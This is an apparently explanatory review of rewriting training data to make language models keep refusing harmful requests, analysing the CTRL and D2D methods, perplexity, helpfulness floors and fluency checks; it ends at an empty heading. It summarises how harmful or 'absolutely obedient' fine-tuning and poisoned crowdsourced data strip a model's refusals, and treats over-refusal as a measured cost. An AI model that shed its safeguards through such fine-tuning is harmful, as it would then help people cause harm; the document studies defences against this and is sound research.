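# Revising training text to make language models safer: checks on text quality and costs to general ability

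## What revising training text means, and what it can cost

Data revision means rewriting text before training a language model on it. A developer has a language model rewrite an existing document, or an existing answer to a question, and puts the revised text in the training data, either in place of the original or beside it. One reason to do this is safety. The developer wants a model that declines harmful queries, meaning requests whose full answer would help someone cause harm, and that keeps declining them after someone trains it further on harmful examples.

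Model developers already commonly rewrite training text, usually to raise scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, cite one project that rephrased two trillion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit a model reads and writes). Revising text for safety uses much the same methods, and it can likewise make the text worse and harm the model trained on it.

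### How a model acquires refusals and loses them

A model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This process adjusts its parameters step by step so that it predicts each next token better. The model learns grammar, facts and reasoning habits at this stage, along with whatever harmful material the text contains.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset, often pairs of a query and a good response. It turns a predictor of web text into an assistant, or a general assistant into a specialist in, say, medical records.

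Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches refusals. Developers train the model on harmful queries paired with refusals, or use reinforcement learning to reward safe answers. They may also clean the pretraining text beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both steps. The developers used automated filters on the pretraining data, then trained a separate model for safety and merged its behaviour into the final one.

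Refusals acquired this way are easy to remove, partly because safety training mainly affects the start of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured how much safety training had changed the predictions of Llama and Gemma models at each point in a harmful answer, and found most of the change in the first few tokens, where a phrase such as "I cannot" would begin. Further training that changes those few tokens can therefore remove most of the protection. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the probability that a response opened with a refusal was initially between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model. Harmful fine-tuning (further training on harmful examples) cut it to between 0.03 and 0.07.

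In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuning on only 100 harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo produce harmful answers again, including to prompts that OpenAI had published as cases its safety training had fixed.

Such examples can arrive through customers. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service: the company does the safety training, the customer uploads a dataset, and the company trains the model on it. *Antibody* (2026) notes that the customer may include harmful data on purpose or by accident. Crowdsourced data is another way in, because a few bad contributors can hide among many good ones. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 crowdsourced examples, 5% of them harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 81.5% of harmful test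 queries. (They describe this as a simulation of pretraining; the model had already gone through the real thing.)

Screening out harmful examples would not fully close the gap, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a conventionally pretrained model on school mathematics problems. Safety training had brought the model's rate of harmful answers close to zero, but after this fine-tuning it rose to 38.8%.

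### Keep, delete, tag or rewrite

A developer who finds a doubtful text in the training data has four options.

Keeping harmful material in the training text takes no extra work, and it can be reasonable. Some researchers suspect that a model needs to have seen such material to recognise it.

Deleting unwanted text, usually called filtering, is the most common choice, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). How well it works depends on what the developer wants to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats kept that knowledge out of a model, and that the effect survived later tampering. Filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. A plausible explanation is that a model can't recall technical details it never saw, but it can learn a general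 willingness to help from almost anywhere in its training text. Filtering also removes whatever else the deleted text contained.

Tagging keeps the text and adds a warning. Maini and colleagues scattered a special marker through unsafe passages so that the model could later avoid continuations likely to produce it. Li and colleagues instead inserted a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every segment.

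Rewriting replaces the text with a version meant to be safe and to keep what was useful. One example from *Safety Pretraining* starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the revised text, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong. The rewrite adds moral context, but the part of the dialogue that the paper prints leaves out the date and the city.

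Direct comparisons between these options are rare, and the two available here disagree. Li and colleagues built a small artificial world of drugs and health outcomes, where a text was harmful only if it started from a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it. They pretrained a separate small model for each option and then applied benign fine-tuning. Harmful queries succeeded 43.2% of the time with the harmful texts deleted and 62.0% with them rewritten. Combining deletion with regular safety verdicts lowered this rate to 2.2%. Deleting every mention of a bad outcome also lowered it to near zero, but reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.46% to 53.89%.

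In experiments on real web text, Maini and colleagues found that rewriting worked better than deletion. Training only on the safest documents gave a rate of 43.8% after benign fine-tuning, worse than the 38.8% for unfiltered text. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe documents lowered the rate to 33.6%. Li and colleagues may have got a different result because they used a fixed template that described the outcome as dangerous, which is much cruder than having a language model compose a new explanation. Their result shows that a rewrite can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often a careful one would.

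### Why anyone would revise harmless text

Besides harmful text, developers can revise text that has nothing wrong with it, such as an answer to an everyday question, in the hope of strengthening the model's preference for safe answers.

Researchers revise everyday answers because these are plentiful, while examples of harmful queries with good refusals are scarce and expensive to collect, especially in specialised fields. Those examples also often differ in tone and structure from the data a customer wants to train on. *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how people can use AI. A plain answer would list applications. In the revised answer, the assistant introduces itself as helpful and responsible, and adds remarks about safe use to the list. The question is harmless, but a model trained on many such answers learns to write more cautiously.

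### Perplexity

To choose among possible revisions, a developer needs a number to rank them by, and the usual one is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given language model. For a text X made of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the definition is

PPL(X) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it, and the sum runs from i = 1 to n.

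If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079. These add up to −4.158, for an average of −1.386. Changing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

If a token with a probability of 0.001 replaces the last one, the perplexity rises to 20, even though the other two tokens are unchanged.

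Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a legal contract will have a lower perplexity for a model trained on contracts than for one trained on recipes. Perplexity doesn't directly measure whether a text is true, useful or well written. For example, a dull sentence repeated many times can have very low perplexity.

*Clean Data Curation* (2024) linked perplexity to safety by observing that, for a safety-trained Llama-3-8B, safe answers had lower perplexity than both everyday text and harmful answers. Its method, CTRL, therefore revises harmless answers to lower their perplexity. D2D, the method in *Data to Defense*, instead adds safety wording and raises perplexity, on the theory that surprising text carries new knowledge. Both studies report safer models, so perplexity alone is unlikely to explain why revised text makes a model safer.

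### Counting harmful answers and needless refusals

Attack success rate is the share of harmful queries that the model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Safety rate is the share that get a safe response, so higher is safer. The two may not add up to 100%. Suppose that out of 100 harmful queries, a model answers 15 harmfully, refuses 80 and produces gibberish for 5. The attack success rate is 15%, and the safety rate is 80% or 85%, depending on whether the judge counts gibberish as safe.

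The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is one reason to be careful when comparing studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are not like for like, because the queries, the judge or the conditions differ. The number of attempts can greatly change the measured rate. If a query has a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer from a model on each independent try, a study that allows one try will record a rate near 5%, while a study of the same model that allows fifty tries and counts any success will record about 92%.

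Neither rate measures over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safety rate but be useless, so over-refusal needs its own test, made of harmless requests. Maini and colleagues sort the responses to such requests into four kinds (helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal) and count the last two as over-refusal.

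### Damage to the text and damage to the model

Revision can lower the quality of the text and of the model trained on it. The revised text may be less fluent than the original, or it may drop facts, as the Duluth example seems to. The trained model may be less helpful, worse at ordinary tasks or too quick to refuse. These two losses are easy to confuse, partly because researchers sometimes use the same measure for both. CTRL and D2D use a helpfulness score, a language model's rating from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, comprehensiveness and useful knowledge. They apply it to candidate revisions before training and to the trained model's answers afterwards.

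Rewritten text can do well on quality checks and still train a worse model. Niklaus and colleagues had several small models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems and other structured formats, then trained new models on the output. Qwen 3 did better than SmolLM2 on ordinary checks of the mathematics problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, all of Qwen 3's texts contained both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. In a separate sample of 10,000 outputs from each, 78.9% of Qwen 3's equations were correct, against 57.3% of SmolLM2's. Yet the models trained on SmolLM2's messier texts did better overall. Averaged over four formats, they scored 59.7 against 46.2 on a reading comprehension test, though the two were about level on school science questions. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that SmolLM2's texts worked better because they were more varied.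 Of the 1,000 Qwen 3 texts, 115 opened with identical words, while the most common opening among the SmolLM2 texts occurred three times. These rewrites had nothing to do with safety, but there is no obvious reason why safety rewrites that overuse one template would not have the same problem.

Checks on the text are still necessary. When *Data to Defense* removed the helpfulness check from its method, the revised texts became disordered fragments. A Llama-3-8B trained on them still had a safety rate of 68.7% after an attack, far above the 15.2% for an undefended model. But its helpfulness score on everyday questions was 1.18 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for the full method. The safety rate alone would have suggested a partly successful defence, even though the model had become nearly useless.

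A claim that revision has "no cost" is therefore meaningful only if it names the test. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, rewriting pages as tables raised scores on the same reading comprehension test by 18.7 points compared with a strong set of ordinary web text, but lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. *DataOrchestra* (2026) similarly reports that models trained only on rewritten text mostly improved on knowledge tests but often did worse on tests of language understanding. *Safety Pretraining* reports no loss of performance, based on nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. On over-refusal, its introduction acknowledges a modest loss of helpfulness, but its evaluation on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects finds none.

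## How a revision loop generates and selects text

Liu and colleagues developed two methods for revising harmless answers, CTRL (May 2024) and D2D (final version November 2025). In both, a language model writes many versions of an answer, and a filter drops the poor ones. The remaining versions are ranked by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and the model rewrites three of them. CTRL selects the least surprising versions, while D2D selects the most surprising.

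For CTRL, Liu and colleagues generated text first and then selected it by perplexity, which anyone can measure on a finished text. Training a model to write low-perplexity answers in one go would have been simpler, but they had no examples of such answers to train it on.

### Getting different texts from one instruction

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two settings change how the software picks.

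Temperature, T, makes the likeliest tokens more or less dominant. It replaces each probability P(w) with

P_T(w) = P(w)^(1/T) / Σ P(w′)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w′. Suppose there are three, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves them alone. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

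Top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the same example at temperature 1, p = 0.8 keeps the tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while p = 0.5 keeps only the most likely token.

CTRL uses five values each for temperature and p (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), which makes 25 combinations. Liu and colleagues tried them all because perplexity rose and fell irregularly when they varied the settings on a few sample answers. Some of the 25 outputs are probably near-duplicates. At p = 0.2 the most likely token is often the only one left, so all five temperatures should give much the same result.

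No single temperature setting minimizes every kind of distortion in rewrites. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how rewriting changes the certainty of claims and found that always choosing the most likely token (temperature zero) increased this distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Earlier studies had found that lower temperatures reduced other kinds of distortion.

### CTRL, and what it costs to run

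CTRL starts with a query and its answer, and prompts a model to revise the answer so that it offers an alternative perspective on the query. This model is apparently the same one that CTRL is meant to protect. The instruction doesn't mention safety.

The model does this once under each of the 25 combinations. CTRL then drops candidates that score too low on helpfulness or on readability (a check of grammatical structure) and, of the rest, keeps the three with the lowest perplexity. It sends each of these back to the model with the same query and instruction. The process stops after five rounds. Keeping a few of the best candidates at each step is called beam search.

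Round one produces 25 texts. Each later round starts from three texts and produces 75. The total for one answer is therefore

25 + 4 × (3 × 25) = 325 generations.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues revised 5% of a 2,000-example dataset, or 100 answers, which takes 32,500 generations. In another they revised 25%, which takes 162,500. Each candidate also needs a perplexity measurement and quality ratings. This is manageable for a small fine-tuning dataset, but it would take a very large amount of compute for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

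### D2D's algorithm

D2D adds a list of safety phrases. To build it, Liu and colleagues collected more than 300 papers from AI and security conferences and used software to extract key terms about safety, privacy, fairness and similar subjects. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to remove terms about attacks, such as "trojaning". This left a seed list of over 500 words and phrases, including "evidence-based", "precautionary" and "reliable sources".

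GPT-4o also does the rewriting. Its instructions are to preserve the information in the answer, work in some phrases from the seed list, add new ideas, and keep the result informative and responsible. The algorithm takes an original answer x₀, the seed list S, the number of texts to keep (k = 3) and the number of rounds (n = 5):

1. Rate the helpfulness of the original, h₀ = help(x₀), and start with the set X₀ = {x₀}.
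2. In round i, have GPT-4o rewrite the texts in Xᵢ₋₁ with phrases from S, under every combination of settings.
3. Measure the perplexity and helpfulness of each candidate t. Discard t if help(t) < 0.9 × h₀.
4. Rank the remaining candidates by perplexity and put the k highest into Xᵢ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until round n, then return Xₙ.

The loop computes perplexity with the model being protected and uses GPT-4o to rate helpfulness. GPT-4o also wrote the text it rates, so its ratings may be too high.

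Liu and colleagues illustrate the selection with three candidate answers to a question about how to use AI. The first is a plain list of steps, with a perplexity of 3.1 and a helpfulness score of 5.0. The second is full of stray symbols, with a perplexity of 60.3 and a score of 1.0. The third is a readable answer with added advice on ethical and responsible use, with a perplexity of 7.8 and a score of 5.0. D2D discards the second as unhelpful and selects the third, while CTRL would select the first.

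D2D uses four values for each setting instead of five, so there are 16 combinations and 16 + 4 × 48 = 208 generations per answer. Liu and colleagues call the method free of overhead, because the rewriting takes place before training and adds no training steps. That is true of training, but the work still has to happen somewhere. Revising 5% of their 10,000 training examples would take 104,000 generations by GPT-4o. (Their main text gives 5% as the default, but their table of settings gives 10%, which would double this.)

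The algorithm, as Liu and colleagues print it, has two weaknesses. Each round chooses only among new candidates and discards the texts they came from, so perplexity can fall if all the acceptable candidates are less surprising than the old texts. The algorithm also has no fallback if every candidate fails the helpfulness test. Neither weakness seems to have caused much trouble in practice. Liu and colleagues report that perplexity rose with more rounds, and that the safety of the trained models stopped improving after about five rounds.

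### The quality floor

If candidates were ranked by perplexity alone, D2D could select random symbols because it looks for high perplexity, and CTRL could select endless repetition because it looks for low perplexity. Both methods therefore need a quality floor, a minimum score that a candidate must reach before its perplexity counts.

In D2D, a candidate's helpfulness score must be at least 90% of the original answer's. If the original scores 5.0, the minimum is 4.5 in every round.

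If D2D instead compared each candidate with the text it was revised from, every round could lower the helpfulness score by another 10%. The minimum acceptable score would fall from 4.5 to 4.05, 3.65, 3.28 and finally 2.95. After five rounds, the text could have lost 41% of its original score (1 − 0.9⁵), even though every revision passed the test. More rounds would lower the minimum further, whereas a minimum based on the original text stays the same however long the loop runs.

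Even the fixed floor allows some loss of helpfulness. The helpfulness score is the average of four ratings. If the judge gives whole numbers, the revision of an original with full marks can lose two points in total and still pass, for example by dropping from 5 to 3 on comprehensiveness alone. If the original scores 4.0, its revision can lose only one point in total.

A bigger limitation is that the floor doesn't guarantee that a revision preserves the original content. After the first round, GPT-4o revises the previous round's text, so its instruction to preserve the information applies to that text rather than the original. The judge rates how well a text answers the query, without comparing it with the original. A revision could therefore swap one accurate detail for another, or lose a detail, and still keep its score.

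Studies of repeated rewriting suggest this is a real risk. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate texts back and forth between languages, such as English and Thai, and found that longer chains lost more of the original information. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that some distortions of expressed certainty grew when a model repeated the same task, while others levelled off. Neither study tested D2D. Its filter may catch some of these errors, but they have more chances to occur in five rounds than in one.

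CTRL's floor is less clear. The main text describes removing candidates whose scores are "significantly lower" than the original's. A footnote gives the practical rule as removing texts whose scores are "lower than 10% of the original value". Read literally, the footnote's rule would let an answer fall from 5.0 to 0.5 and still pass, so it would exclude almost nothing on CTRL's printed 0-to-5 scale. Liu and colleagues more likely meant scores more than 10% below the original, which is the rule they later wrote into D2D. Average readability and helpfulness held steady or improved on the 100 texts they checked. This also suggests a stricter filter, though good rewriting could have produced the same averages under a loose one.

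The floor matters because without it, as described earlier, D2D's trained model was nearly useless but still seemed partly safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found a related problem in models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as answering yes or no. Some could no longer write coherent free-form answers, and standard safety tests then gave inconsistent results. The paper recommends always measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside their safety. Perplexity can therefore be useful for checking a trained model as well as for choosing its training text.

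### Why one method lowers perplexity and the other raises it

CTRL starts from a safety-trained model, for which safe answers already have low perplexity, meaning that the model predicts them well. Liu and colleagues expected that training on lower-perplexity text would reinforce the model's existing behavior. They acknowledge that low-perplexity texts aren't always safe. Their reasoning is also partly backwards, because safe answers tend to have low perplexity, but it doesn't follow that lowering the perplexity of a recipe makes it teach safety.

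*Buckle Up* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the D2D paper, from October 2024, explains the reversal. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B before and after harmful fine-tuning. After the attack, harmful answers were less surprising to the models than safe ones, the opposite of the usual order. Safe text is therefore unfamiliar to a compromised model, and Liu and colleagues reasoned that the model would learn more from unfamiliar text. They looked for text that contained safety wording and was surprising to a compromised model.

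The two rationales don't directly contradict each other, because they concern models in different states. But D2D also uses its revised texts before an attack, when the model is still safe and should find safety wording familiar, and its results are much weaker there. For Llama-3-8B, the safety rate was 44.6% when training on revised texts came before the attack and 91.7% when it came after. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to order, since the most recent training tends to have the most influence. Order may well explain the whole gap, but one would also expect this result if surprising safety text mainly helps models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

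The way training works may reconcile the two methods. Training reduces the loss, which for a given text is the average of −log p over its tokens, or the logarithm of its perplexity. In the example above, the plain answer has a loss of log 3.1 ≈ 1.13 and the answer with safety advice has a loss of log 7.8 ≈ 2.05. Text with a higher loss usually changes the model more. A large change is useful if the text teaches the model something about safety, but otherwise it is risky because it may disturb the refusals that the model already has. This could explain why CTRL, which adds no safety content, selects more familiar text while D2D selects more surprising text, although neither paper tests the idea.

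Liu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence for their account. After D2D, formerly compromised models assigned higher probability to safe answers and lower probability to harmful ones, while the probability of everyday text changed little. However, almost any successful safety training would have this effect, because a model that has become more likely to write refusals gives them a higher probability by definition. The measurement confirms that the training worked, but not that choosing high-perplexity text was the reason.

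High perplexity alone does not make training text protective. In a later preprint of D2D, Liu and colleagues started with a training set in which 10% of the examples were harmful and deleted the most surprising texts, meaning those with the highest perplexity under a model that was still safe. Deleting the top 20% raised the safety rate of Llama-3-8B from 15.2% to 34.7%, and deleting the top half raised it to 51.2%. Deleting the same amounts at random lowered it to 12.9% and 8.4%. The harmful examples were probably among the most surprising texts, so the result supports using perplexity as a crude detector of harmful data. It provides little evidence about whether surprising but harmless text is good or bad for safety.

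### Perplexity or safety wording?

D2D both adds safety phrases to an answer and selects for surprise. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to measure how much each contributes. The table gives the safety rates for Llama-3-8B when they used revised texts before, during and after an attack. One attack trained the model on explicitly harmful examples, and the other trained it to play an "absolutely obedient" assistant.

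| Version of D2D | Explicitly harmful examples | Obedience examples |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Full method | 99.2% | 100% |
| Without the seed list | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| Without varied sampling | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Without the helpfulness floor | 68.7% | 71.8% |

Removing the seed list of safety phrases reduced safety the most. Against explicitly harmful examples, the full method raised the safety rate by 84.0 percentage points over no defence, while the version without the phrases raised it by only 37.4. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on the phrases. The drop was larger for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, whose safety rate fell from 92.1% to 27.1%.

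The row for varied sampling comes closest to a test of perplexity selection. According to Liu and colleagues, the rewriting model here produced only as many texts as the next round needed, so the ranking could filter out few or none. The safety phrases stayed, and the safety rate was still 81.2%. Selection for high perplexity and the variety from more sampling therefore added about 18 points together, compared with about 47 for the seed list. These contributions may not sum to the total effect, since the parts may depend on each other.

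Another result in *Buckle Up* also suggests that most of the safety improvement comes from safety content. Liu and colleagues replaced the everyday answers with texts that were already about safety. Without revision, these texts gave Llama-3-8B a safety rate of 90.7% against explicitly harmful examples, and revising them raised it to 100%.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The safety rates for Llama-3-8B are identical to the decimal in the 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper, although the later version describes half as many revised examples, longer texts and a larger batch size (the number of examples a model processes at a time). It is unclear which set-up produced them. One of the versions also seems to contain a copying error. The results with parts removed that appear under Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B in 2024 appear under Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B in 2025. This doesn't affect the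 Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-4B results, but it means the figures for the other two models can't serve as independent confirmation.

Chance could also account for small differences. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Variation of that size couldn't plausibly explain the effect of the seed list. The 18-point effect of varied sampling is less certain, since Liu and colleagues report only one value for each safety rate.

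A cleaner test would compare choosing the most surprising, the least surprising and a random candidate, while keeping the rewriting model, seed list and floor the same. No version of D2D includes this test, and CTRL lacks a similar comparison. In one experiment, adding CTRL's revised texts cut Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 81.5% to 23.5%, but Liu and colleagues compared this only with training without CTRL, so the effect could come from the low perplexity or from the rewriting itself.

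### Rewriting without any ranking

Rewriting alone can probably help. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two sets of ordinary questions, once with the datasets' answers and once with the model's own. Training on its own answers damaged the model's safety far less. On one dataset, training on its own answers made the model slightly safer after one pass through the data, though further training caused a small loss of safety. A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, so this result fits CTRL's rationale. The result also suggests that a developer may get much of the benefit without 325 attempts per answer.

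Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a method. The model rewrites each training answer once, using the original as a reference, and then trains on its own version. The method uses no safety phrases or perplexity ranking. For mathematics problems, a simple check restores the original answer if the rewrite reaches a different result. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on Dolly, a dataset of everyday instructions, lowered its safety rate from 99.8% to 81.7%. With rewritten answers, the rate fell only to 96.4%. The benefit was larger when the harmful queries included added text designed to defeat refusals. In that test, the safety rate was 26.5% after training on the original answers and 72.7% after training on the rewritten ones.

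Those tests used benign fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues also tried self-distillation against harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B it reached 87.8% against explicitly harmful examples, slightly better than D2D's 83.6% when D2D's revised texts were added only during the attack. Against the obedience examples it did much worse, at 64.2% compared with D2D's 85.2%. The comparison is uneven, because D2D revised only a small share of the data and left the harmful examples alone, while self-distillation rewrites the training data in general. If that included the harmful examples, a safe model may have turned some of them into refusals, which would protect it for a reason that has little to do with perplexity or style.

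## Checking that revised text is fluent

Fluency is the degree to which a text reads as well-formed natural language, whatever it says. A revision loop such as CTRL or D2D produces hundreds of candidates for every answer, too many for people to read, so the developer needs an automatic check. The available checks measure properties that usually accompany fluency, such as ordinary grammar or predictable wording, but a text can do well on any one of them and still read badly.

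### CTRL's readability score

CTRL's check covers only grammatical structure. Software tags each word of a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner (a word like "the" or "a"). It then compares the sequence of tags with those of every sentence in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English prose with over 50,000 sentences. For each comparison it finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tags that occurs in both sentences in the same order. Other tags may come in between. The readability of a sentence S is

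R(S) = max over x in C of length(LCS(T_S, T_x)) / length(T_S)

where C is the corpus, T_S and T_x are the tag sequences of S and of a corpus sentence x, and LCS is their longest common subsequence. The score runs from 0 to 1, and only the best match counts.

For example, the sentence "The cat chased a mouse" has the tags determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. If the corpus contained "The committee approved the old budget", which has the same tags plus an adjective before the last noun, all five tags would match in order after skipping the adjective, and the score would be 5/5 = 1. If the best match in the corpus shared only four tags in the right order, the score would be 4/5 = 0.8.

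The score doesn't depend on the words themselves, so "The budget chased a Tuesday" also scores 1. Even word order matters less than one would expect. Scrambling the first sentence gives "Mouse a chased cat the", with the tags noun, determiner, verb, noun, determiner. If the corpus contained the ordinary sentence "The mayor of the city said the council would meet the governor", the scrambled sentence would also score 5/5, because "mayor", "the", "said", "council" and "the" occur in that order and have those tags.

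This happens because the method allows gaps and divides by the length of the revised sentence alone, so extra words in the corpus sentence don't lower the score. With 50,000 sentences to match against, a short string of tags has a good chance of appearing in a long one. "Cat cat cat cat" would score 1 if any sentence in the corpus had four nouns. Dividing by the length of the longer sentence would be stricter, and would give the scrambled example only 5/12, or 0.42, for its match with the sentence about the mayor.

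The score also tends to favour short sentences, because a full match is harder to find for long ones. It is slow to compute, too. At one sentence per candidate, scoring CTRL's 325 candidates would take more than 16 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues reported that the readability of CTRL's texts held steady, but this is weak evidence of quality, because most text can score close to the maximum and the score would probably hold steady anyway.

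D2D drops this check. Its only protection against badly written text is the helpfulness score, a quarter of which is a rating for clarity.

### Perplexity as a fluency check

Perplexity is a more common measure of fluency than matching tags. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, describe it as the typical choice in research on text style transfer (rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content). Researchers usually compute it with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Garbled text should have high perplexity because a language model assigns low probability to many of its tokens. In D2D's example of three candidate answers, the one full of stray symbols did have by far the highest perplexity.

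Low perplexity is weaker evidence that a text is fluent than high perplexity is that it is disordered, because repetition also lowers perplexity. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 20, and a text consists of ten copies of it. After the first copy, the model can easily predict the rest, say with a probability of 0.95 for each token. The average of −log p over all 100 tokens is then (10 × 2.996 + 90 × 0.051) / 100 ≈ 0.346, which gives a perplexity of about 1.4, so the repetitive text would be rated far more fluent than the single sentence.

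Perplexity is also a circular check on CTRL's output. CTRL keeps the candidates with the lowest perplexity, so its output will have low perplexity whether or not it reads well. Liu and colleagues avoid this mistake by judging quality on readability and helpfulness, and they report the fall in perplexity as the aim of the method.

Measuring perplexity with a second model would only partly solve this, because different models tend to assign low perplexity to the same text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times, starting each time from the previous paraphrase. The texts became more and more predictable to the models that wrote them, and also to Llama-3-8B when other models had written them.

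D2D has the opposite problem. A text can be surprising because it contains new information or because it contains mistakes, and a search for the highest perplexity selects for both. When Wang and colleagues chose the most surprising of several paraphrases in each round, the texts drifted further from the original meaning. At a high enough temperature, the output became nonsense. In D2D, only the helpfulness floor has to prevent these problems, which explains why removing it was so damaging.

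Perplexity is probably most useful for finding outliers. A developer could measure the range of perplexity in the original dataset and flag any revised text that falls far above or below it. This would catch the stray symbols and the endless repetition, though it couldn't rank the texts in between.

### Counting repeated phrases with distinct-n

Distinct-n measures repetition directly. It is the share of word sequences in a text that are unique:

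distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

Two revised answers might begin "Always check reliable sources before cooking rice" and "Always check reliable sources before buying shoes". Each opening has six two-word sequences, all different, so its distinct-2 is 6/6 = 1. Together they have twelve, but the second opening repeats four from the first, so only eight are different and the pair's distinct-2 is 8/12, or about 0.67.

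A developer who scored every answer separately would therefore miss the shared warning. D2D seems especially prone to this repetition because all its revisions draw on one list of safety phrases, such as "it's important to follow safe practices when...". Scoring the whole revised dataset together, or just the first few words of every answer, would be more informative.

Distinct-n is a flawed measure of fluency. A random list of different words scores 1, the maximum. Long texts usually score lower than short ones because they repeat common words and phrases, so a revision that adds safety advice may score below its original even if it is well written. Comparing samples of equal length avoids this length effect.

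Distinct-n also fails to detect when texts share a structure and meaning but use different words. "Always check reliable sources before cooking rice" and "Never trust unknown websites when buying shoes" share no words, but they have nearly the same structure and make nearly the same point. Text written by chat models may have this problem. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a study from the previous year in which instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, made word choice more varied but sentence structure and meaning less varied. Distinct-n could then improve even as the texts became more alike.

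### Classifiers, clarity ratings and human readers

A grammatical acceptability classifier estimates the probability that a sentence is well formed. According to *SynthDetoxM* (2025), earlier English work on detoxification (rewriting insulting text politely) used classifiers trained on CoLA, a set of sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable or unacceptable.

Such a classifier should reject "Mouse a chased cat the", which CTRL's readability score may accept. It should accept "The budget chased a Tuesday", because it is grammatical. It also judges sentences one at a time, so a text that repeats a good sentence or jumps between unrelated ones can pass. It is likely to wrongly reject some lists, headings and computer code, because they look little like the examples in CoLA.

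A language model can read the whole answer and rate its clarity. Both CTRL and D2D give the model a written description of each score. The top score is for text that is "exceptionally clear, concise, and well-structured", and the bottom score is for text full of grammatical errors. CTRL's scale has six levels, from 0 to 5. D2D shortens it to run from 1 to 5 by removing the level for text that is mostly clear, with few grammatical errors. A judge using D2D's scale must give such a text either a 3, for writing that is generally clear but may have errors that hinder understanding, or a 4, for writing without any significant issues.

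A bigger weakness is that D2D's floor applies to the average of the four ratings. If an original answer has full marks, its revision can drop to a 3 for clarity and still pass, even if some of its sentences are hard to follow. This loss may be tolerable in a single text, but it would be more of a concern throughout a dataset.

People can also read the texts, which is impractical for every candidate but feasible for a sample of the final ones. If 5% of the revised answers were badly written, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). Liu and colleagues relied on automatic scores for both methods, although a sample of this size would have taken little time to read.

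### How well the scores match human judgment

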